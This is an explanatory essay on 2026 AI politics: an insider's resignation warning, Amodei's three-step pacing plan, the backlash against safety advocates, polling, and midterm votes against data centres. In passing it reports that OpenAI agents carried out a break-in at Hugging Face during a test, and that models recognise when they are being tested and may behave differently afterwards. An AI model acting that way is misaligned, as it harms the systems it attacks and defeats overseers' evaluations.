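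Soares accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of disaster, officials would close it at once. Its engineers, he added, would look bad if they began by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz also wanted a blunter opening but thought the vague wording was worth it because it attracted more signatories, including more important ones.

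The list covered a small part of the industry. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. One estimate in Mowshowitz's article is that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed. The estimate used LinkedIn's employee numbers, which include lawyers and salespeople, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Some of the signatories' bosses disagreed with them. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

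### How Coxon's post reached Congress

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he trained new models on huge amounts of data. On the evening of 8 September the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him. Eighteen minutes later, according to The Stanford Review, he posted his thread from an X account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, had shared it.

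He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that senior researchers chose calmer words for the press than they used in private. Two of his former colleagues then publicly agreed with him, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger's reply was arguably bigger news than the resignation, because he still worked at Anthropic.

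The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) covered it the next day, and Fox News, CBS News and MSNBC featured Coxon within two days. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

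Soares told *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that when he recently went to Washington to meet one representative, about six came through the room with questions like "How much time do we have?" Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. According to an observer quoted by Mowshowitz, a senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. The observer shared the witnesses' concerns, so his account may reflect what he hoped to hear.

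Earlier resignations had drawn far fewer views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. He offers two explanations for the difference. One is that most Americans had since turned against new data centres, which gave Coxon a receptive audience. The other is that people believed the warning partly because they kept seeing it, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so the view count is not evidence that Coxon was right. The break-in at Hugging Face probably mattered at least as much as either factor, since people who resent a data centre over their electricity bills have no particular reason to expect extinction.

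Coxon was much clearer about the danger than about the remedy. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that he never told people what to do. Coxon did write that the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree on pace. Curi's headline called him a whistleblower, but he told her he had not seen his employer, Anthropic, compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would under pressure.

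### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

His reasons are that AI systems have begun to help build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what agents may do without instructions. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

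His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree with each other.
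- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

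The third step is difficult because Amodei wants China to cooperate but also wants to deny it advanced chips, so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so it was a mistake to ask only whether to build it. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Amodei answers that a careful company at the front can make its rivals more careful. That works only if the most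 careful company is careful enough, and Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for the hardest part of the problem.

### What voters thought in September

On 16 September David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, posted new figures on how important voters consider AI as an issue. He said its importance was "increasing as much in the last week as the previous year combined". That week included Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay and the news coverage of both, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to Coxon.

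Shor also reported that 80 per cent of voters thought AI was very or somewhat likely to "cause widespread job loss in the next five to ten years". Sixty-four per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters had primed them about the risk from China.

The 64 per cent figure is weaker than it looks because the wording combines "somewhat likely" with "could". Someone who sees a one-in-fifty chance of extinction could agree. When another user asked where AI now ranked among voters' concerns, Shor said 22nd out of 39, roughly level with crime. Most voters evidently found the danger believable but cared more about many other things. More of them expected job losses than a threat to survival, so campaigners who talk about work still have the larger audience.

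### Whether the warnings are marketing

Brian Merchant argued in 2023 that talk of all-powerful AI works as advertising. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public gave that suspicion new force. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also boasting of a possible $30 trillion market.

Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing in the thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Curi that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value. However, he still held shares in OpenAI. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure, and would hardly do so if they thought such talk helped sales. This is a good defence of the employees, but it is less useful to Amodei, who decides what Anthropic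 says and could be sincere while also impressing investors.

A second suspicion is that the companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the accusation that safety groups promote regulation favouring Anthropic, whose early investors included two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic replies that it wants more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. The accusation is most plausible for Amodei's second step, because an agreement to limit progress would help whichever company was ahead when it began, and Karpf thinks that was Anthropic. It is less plausible for the evaluators, because they would also report on Anthropic, and a rule covering only the most powerful models would place no burden on small competitors. Amodei also opposes a broad federal law overriding state AI rules, which many technology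 companies would welcome.

Other critics see a campaign by effective altruists. In 2025 David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, argued the same about Coxon. It cited the timing of the Journal's interview and links between Encode AI, the letter's organisers and the movement's donors.

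The Stanford Review shows that Coxon planned his publicity and had allies ready. But sources often give one newspaper an interview in advance, and a planned warning may still be true. Much of the remaining evidence is about who had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and who had once dated whom. The Review also wrongly says the July letter called on the government to slow AI down.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR, which tests AI models, and called it Anthropic's favoured evaluator. The paper objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether her staff can test a model. It would be fairer to ask who chooses the evaluators, because an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason not to offend that company.

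### Model Republic's count of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out where these attacks were coming from. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, and published the analysis on 25 September in its outlet Model Republic. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another linked AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticised METR. All nine had existed for a long time and rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

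Johnston concluded that much of the material came from, or spread through, an overlapping set of accounts connected with the AI industry and the White House. These included the accounts of the political fund Leading the Future, the advocacy group Innovation Council Action and Marc Andreessen's investment firm. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

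Johnston's method can show who was posting, but not that anyone coordinated or paid them. He searched for attacks on safety advocates, so he could not compare them with safety groups' promotion of Coxon's thread. Sincere critics responding to the biggest AI story of the year would also explain the sharp rise after 8 September. Johnston is himself a participant in this argument, since his organisation campaigns against the companies he was studying.

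He acknowledges that many well-funded groups on his own side are trying to publicise AI risk, and writes that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". He argues that the accusation of running an influence campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

Later evidence of payments strengthens that claim. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money over more than a year to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose the payments. One post that included a disclosure named Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future.

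Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI with two accounts that seemed to be opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" had posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the fire at Altman's house. If the connection is right, people working for the industry's allies were producing some of the violent talk that those allies blamed on safety advocates. The article also argues that money probably couldn't have bought Coxon's audience, because if it could, the AI industry would have a much better image.

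### What an insider's authority rests on

Coxon told Curi that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact" of his work. An outsider could only guess how common this is. It matters because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Coxon gave up money to speak, and colleagues who had more to lose confirmed what he said.

None of this makes him an expert on whether humanity will survive. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a personal judgement about systems that do not exist yet, so there are no past cases to check it against. The companies also tend to attract people who already expect AI to become enormously powerful, so agreement among their employees is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers in general would be. Coxon's thread is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker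 evidence that those beliefs are correct.

News organisations have reasons to prefer witnesses who quit AI companies. A resignation gives reporters a dated event and a person to write about, and they can hardly claim that someone who trained the models doesn't understand them. People who label training data or lose work to a chatbot also know AI first-hand, but the Wall Street Journal seldom interviews them when they leave their jobs.

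The technology critic Karpf has spent years picking apart the manifestos of technology executives. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who writes critically about digital technology, was more shocked by the replies from Anthropic's staff than by the resignation. He titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Readers who agree with Newport would see Hubinger's honesty as an admission about Anthropic, not as a reason to trust the company more.

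Karpf's conclusion holds whether or not Amodei is sincere. If Amodei exaggerates the danger, he should not be writing the rules, and if he is right, the decision is too important to leave to a company that profits from going ahead. Amodei partly accepts this in his own plan, which brings in outside evaluators and governments. But the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and the public would still have no say in whether the company should build a superintelligence.

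## Votes against data centres, November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, towns in ten states voted on data centres, the large buildings of computers that companies use to train and run AI. The industry lost all but one of these votes. Most opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, not human extinction. Some also hope to slow AI itself, because companies rely on data centres to make more powerful models.

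### Why residents object

A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). A utility that supplies several of them may need new power stations and lines, and may spread the cost over all its customers. In New Jersey, the utility PSE&G estimated that demand from data centres could rise from 785 to 3,084 megawatts in five years, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition of 60+ Groups Urge N.J. Governor to Pause Data Center Construction*. Data centres also often use water for cooling, and the state had been in drought since late 2024. In Vineland, residents said "a constant humming noise" from a site under construction disturbed their sleep.

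Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction. People there told a reporter that they already struggled to pay their bills and feared what they would have to cut next, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). They also complained that officials had told them too little about the projects.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The groups saw their challenge as part of a much older dispute over who profits from industry and who has to live beside it.

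Few of these people object to AI itself. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI or development in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. But in exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a nearby data centre than those who thought it would do harm. Data centres are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote on.

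### From zoning disputes to a national moratorium

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centres. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives the project's earlier figures, and the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (2026) gives the later ones.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
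| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | Nearly $68 billion |

These totals include both projects that residents stopped permanently and projects they only delayed. The 2025 report also acknowledged that opposition may have grown partly because companies were proposing more sites.

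Politicians began to notice the opposition. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility, and one of them said data centres had been voters' second-biggest concern, just behind the cost of living. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Irreversible Harm,' 100+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed the industry, but in August he froze new connections to the grid. Requests had reached more than five times the grid's record peak demand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

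Bernie Sanders made it a national issue. He called for a moratorium in December 2025, and Thubron (2025), in *Bernie Sanders calls for a pause on new AI data centers*, quotes him as saying that it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists some of the subjects those laws would have to cover:

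- electricity bills and damage to the environment;
- jobs lost to automation;
- union labour on construction sites;
- federal oversight of AI systems.

The last item could cover the safety advocates' main concern. The two sponsors also warned of a race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet", according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center* (2026). But the bill sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a weak oversight law might end the moratorium.

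John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, replied that "a moratorium is China First". The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said a moratorium would destroy hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. In June, however, more than 500 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium in a letter organised by the campaign group Food & Water Watch. The passages quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) are about energy, water, prices and lost jobs.

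### Forty of 41, or 44 of 45

News reports disagreed about how many local measures went against the data centre industry. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports 40 of 41, while Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* gives 44 of 45. The count was already complete for all 41 measures, so late results do not explain the gap. The larger total matches a list by Rosebud Consulting, which appears in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Both lists seem to include 21 measures from Ohio, so the difference is probably in which measures from other states were counted.

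Both also have the same single exception, Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, Harwood's voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved very large industrial projects. Rejecting this extra safeguard did not amount to approving a data centre.

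The successful measures also varied. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, but many banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Several measures in Maine stopped construction for 180 days. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

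The places that voted were not typical, because more than half of the measures began as petitions by citizens who were already organised. In Upper Sandusky, campaigners found just before the deadline that they were 20 signatures short, then collected enough to qualify with 17 to spare, according to Huffman's *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* in Alaska Native News. About 77 per cent of voters then supported the ban.

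But the opposition extends well beyond such towns. In an NBC exit poll, 76 per cent of voters nationwide said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

### What the campaign money bought

Committees that favoured AI regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections and those that opposed it spent $27.9 million, according to Gage, who used federal filings up to 6 November. The largest networks claim to have spent more. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, put its spending at more than $63 million, and that the pro-industry Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

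Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the winners held safe seats. In the general election its network entered three competitive races and lost them all. Public First backed 17 candidates and 10 won.

Tomorrow Together, which supports regulating both AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. Gage counts it among the AI Populists, who oppose the industry over power and wealth. However, its six targets were all Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that day. The committee might have done just as well by attacking the same six people over another issue, such as petrol prices.

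The best-known statistic from the election comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 per cent) or a major factor in it (33 per cent). But voters could give the same answer about several issues, and the Center for AI Safety points out that more of them did so for government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as the most important issue. The institute opposes a national ban, but the figure is consistent with a September poll in which AI ranked 22nd of 39 concerns.

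The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question. A voter who feared superintelligence and one who was angry about her electricity bill could give the same answer, so the 56 per cent cannot show how many people voted on either issue.

### Whether blocking data centres makes AI safer

The Center for AI Safety doubts that banning data centres would hold back dangerous AI, although more computing power is one of the main ways to make AI models more capable. If some states refuse data centres, companies will build in others, and if the whole country refuses, they will build abroad. Engineers can also make models more capable without extra computing power by improving their algorithms. AI might therefore become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slowed it down. The center concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on how companies develop AI, wherever their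 computers are.

The evidence so far mostly supports the center's view of local bans. More than 300 bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is hard to reconcile with Data Center Watch's count of 120 projects blocked or delayed in six months. This may be because residents often stop a project without a ban, for example by persuading a council to refuse permission.

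The evidence that construction moves abroad is weaker. The Cato Institute mentions that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but companies usually plan such investments long before announcing them, so the American votes may not have influenced this one.

The AI Populists can answer that slowing construction wins time and bargaining power. Sanders made the argument about time when he spoke of letting democracy catch up. The argument about bargaining is that AI companies need land, electricity and permits, so people who can withhold these can ask for something in return. The Nottinghamshire knitters tried much the same when they held the hosiers' jack-wires hostage, but the hosiers did not give way.

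Opponents of data centres have had some success. In March 2026 AI companies signed a White House pledge that data centres would not raise household electricity bills. After the November votes, an industry group called Infrastructure for America announced another voluntary pledge, on transparency, community investment and the strain on power and water supplies. But the companies were responding to protesters' complaints, and neither pledge covers testing AI models or limiting what they can do. This kind of bargaining will make AI safer only if opponents ask for safety measures.

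### Amazon's site in Sunbury

In November, more than 78 per cent of voters in Sunbury, Ohio, which has fewer than 9,000 residents, supported a ban on data centres larger than 25 megawatts. Amazon planned to start building a $2 billion data centre there in 2028, with property tax breaks that could have lasted for more than 30 years. Trey Dockendorf, who helped organise the campaign, said the ban gave residents more influence over what happens in their town, according to Alaska Native News.

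To see how the ban might affect AI progress, suppose that an AI company needs 1,000 megawatts to train its next model, that 200 of them would have come from Sunbury, and that better algorithms halve the power needed every year. (All three numbers are invented.) If Amazon builds the same capacity in another town, the ban causes no delay. If Amazon cannot build it anywhere, the company has 800 megawatts and must wait about four months for better algorithms to make up the difference. Even that delay would not begin until the data centre would have opened, probably in 2029 or later, which is very late for anyone who shares Jacob Coxon's fear of extinction before 2030.

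Sunbury has more bargaining power over local matters than over how AI models are tested. If Amazon still wants the site, it could offer to pay for the power lines and give up the tax breaks, and residents could then vote on changing the ban. But if Sunbury demanded that outsiders test every AI model trained there, Amazon would probably go to a town that asked for less.

Congress is in a stronger position, because companies could not avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state. In the same example, a moratorium that halved the available power would cause a one-year delay. That would be a considerable gain, since Dario Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research.

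Companies could still build abroad, though, unless Congress also restricted exports of AI chips. And if the moratorium ended without new rules, it could lead to the sudden jump in capability that Matthew Barnett warned about. Local bans are a sensible way for a town to protect itself, but they would do little to prevent extinction. A national moratorium could do more, provided Congress used the time to regulate how companies train AI.

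### How far safety groups have joined in

Residents, environmental groups and AI Populists have done most of the campaigning. Common Dreams named Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth and the Center for Food Safety among the signatories of the June letter, but no AI safety organisation. The July protests by Humans First are a partial exception, because the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group. The center now doubts that such campaigns do much about catastrophic risk.

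AI safety funding went mainly to candidates. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Anthropic depends on data centres, so it could hardly finance a general campaign against them. NDTV Profit describes both Public First and Leading the Future as "unabashed promoters of AI".

Even so, safety campaigners benefited from the issue. The Israeli news site ynet (2026), drawing on a Politico investigation, reports that they turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns such as jobs, children's safety and above all data centres. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 elections. This approach wins more votes, but a politician elected because of anger about electricity bills may lose interest in AI once the bills fall.

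Some politicians have nevertheless adopted both causes. Micah Lasher, who won a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, supports a moratorium on data centres and co-sponsored the state's AI safety law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future helped Lasher win by spending $8 million to defeat his rival Alex Bores, the law's main author. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator for Michigan, campaigned against data centres and also favours stronger measures such as a pause on AI development.

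### After the vote

Investors sold shares in AI companies after the election, partly because they feared more restrictions on construction. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said that construction would continue and that the local measures would mostly not affect existing projects, according to UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers*. He is probably right about existing projects, because state law often protects a developer who already has approval.

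Opponents quickly sought further restrictions. The campaign group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put a ban on sites above 25 megawatts into the state constitution in 2027. In the week after the election, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged his party to pass a moratorium before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On 17 November, a group of House Democrats held a press conference with Food & Water Watch to support the Sanders bill, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reports. The next day, 115 groups asked for a data centre moratorium on public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

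Texas may be the best test of whether blocked construction moves elsewhere. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised to halt new data centres until the state has better safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, Texas accounts for about a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. Companies would therefore find it much harder to replace than Sunbury.

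A national moratorium is unlikely while Trump is president, because he supports the industry and can veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats will have 56 and about 250. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the AI safety careers group 80,000 Hours, therefore starts *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* with measures that many Republicans might accept: protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, making companies report dangerous incidents to Congress and tightening controls on chip exports to China. The first two would apply wherever in the country a company trained its models.
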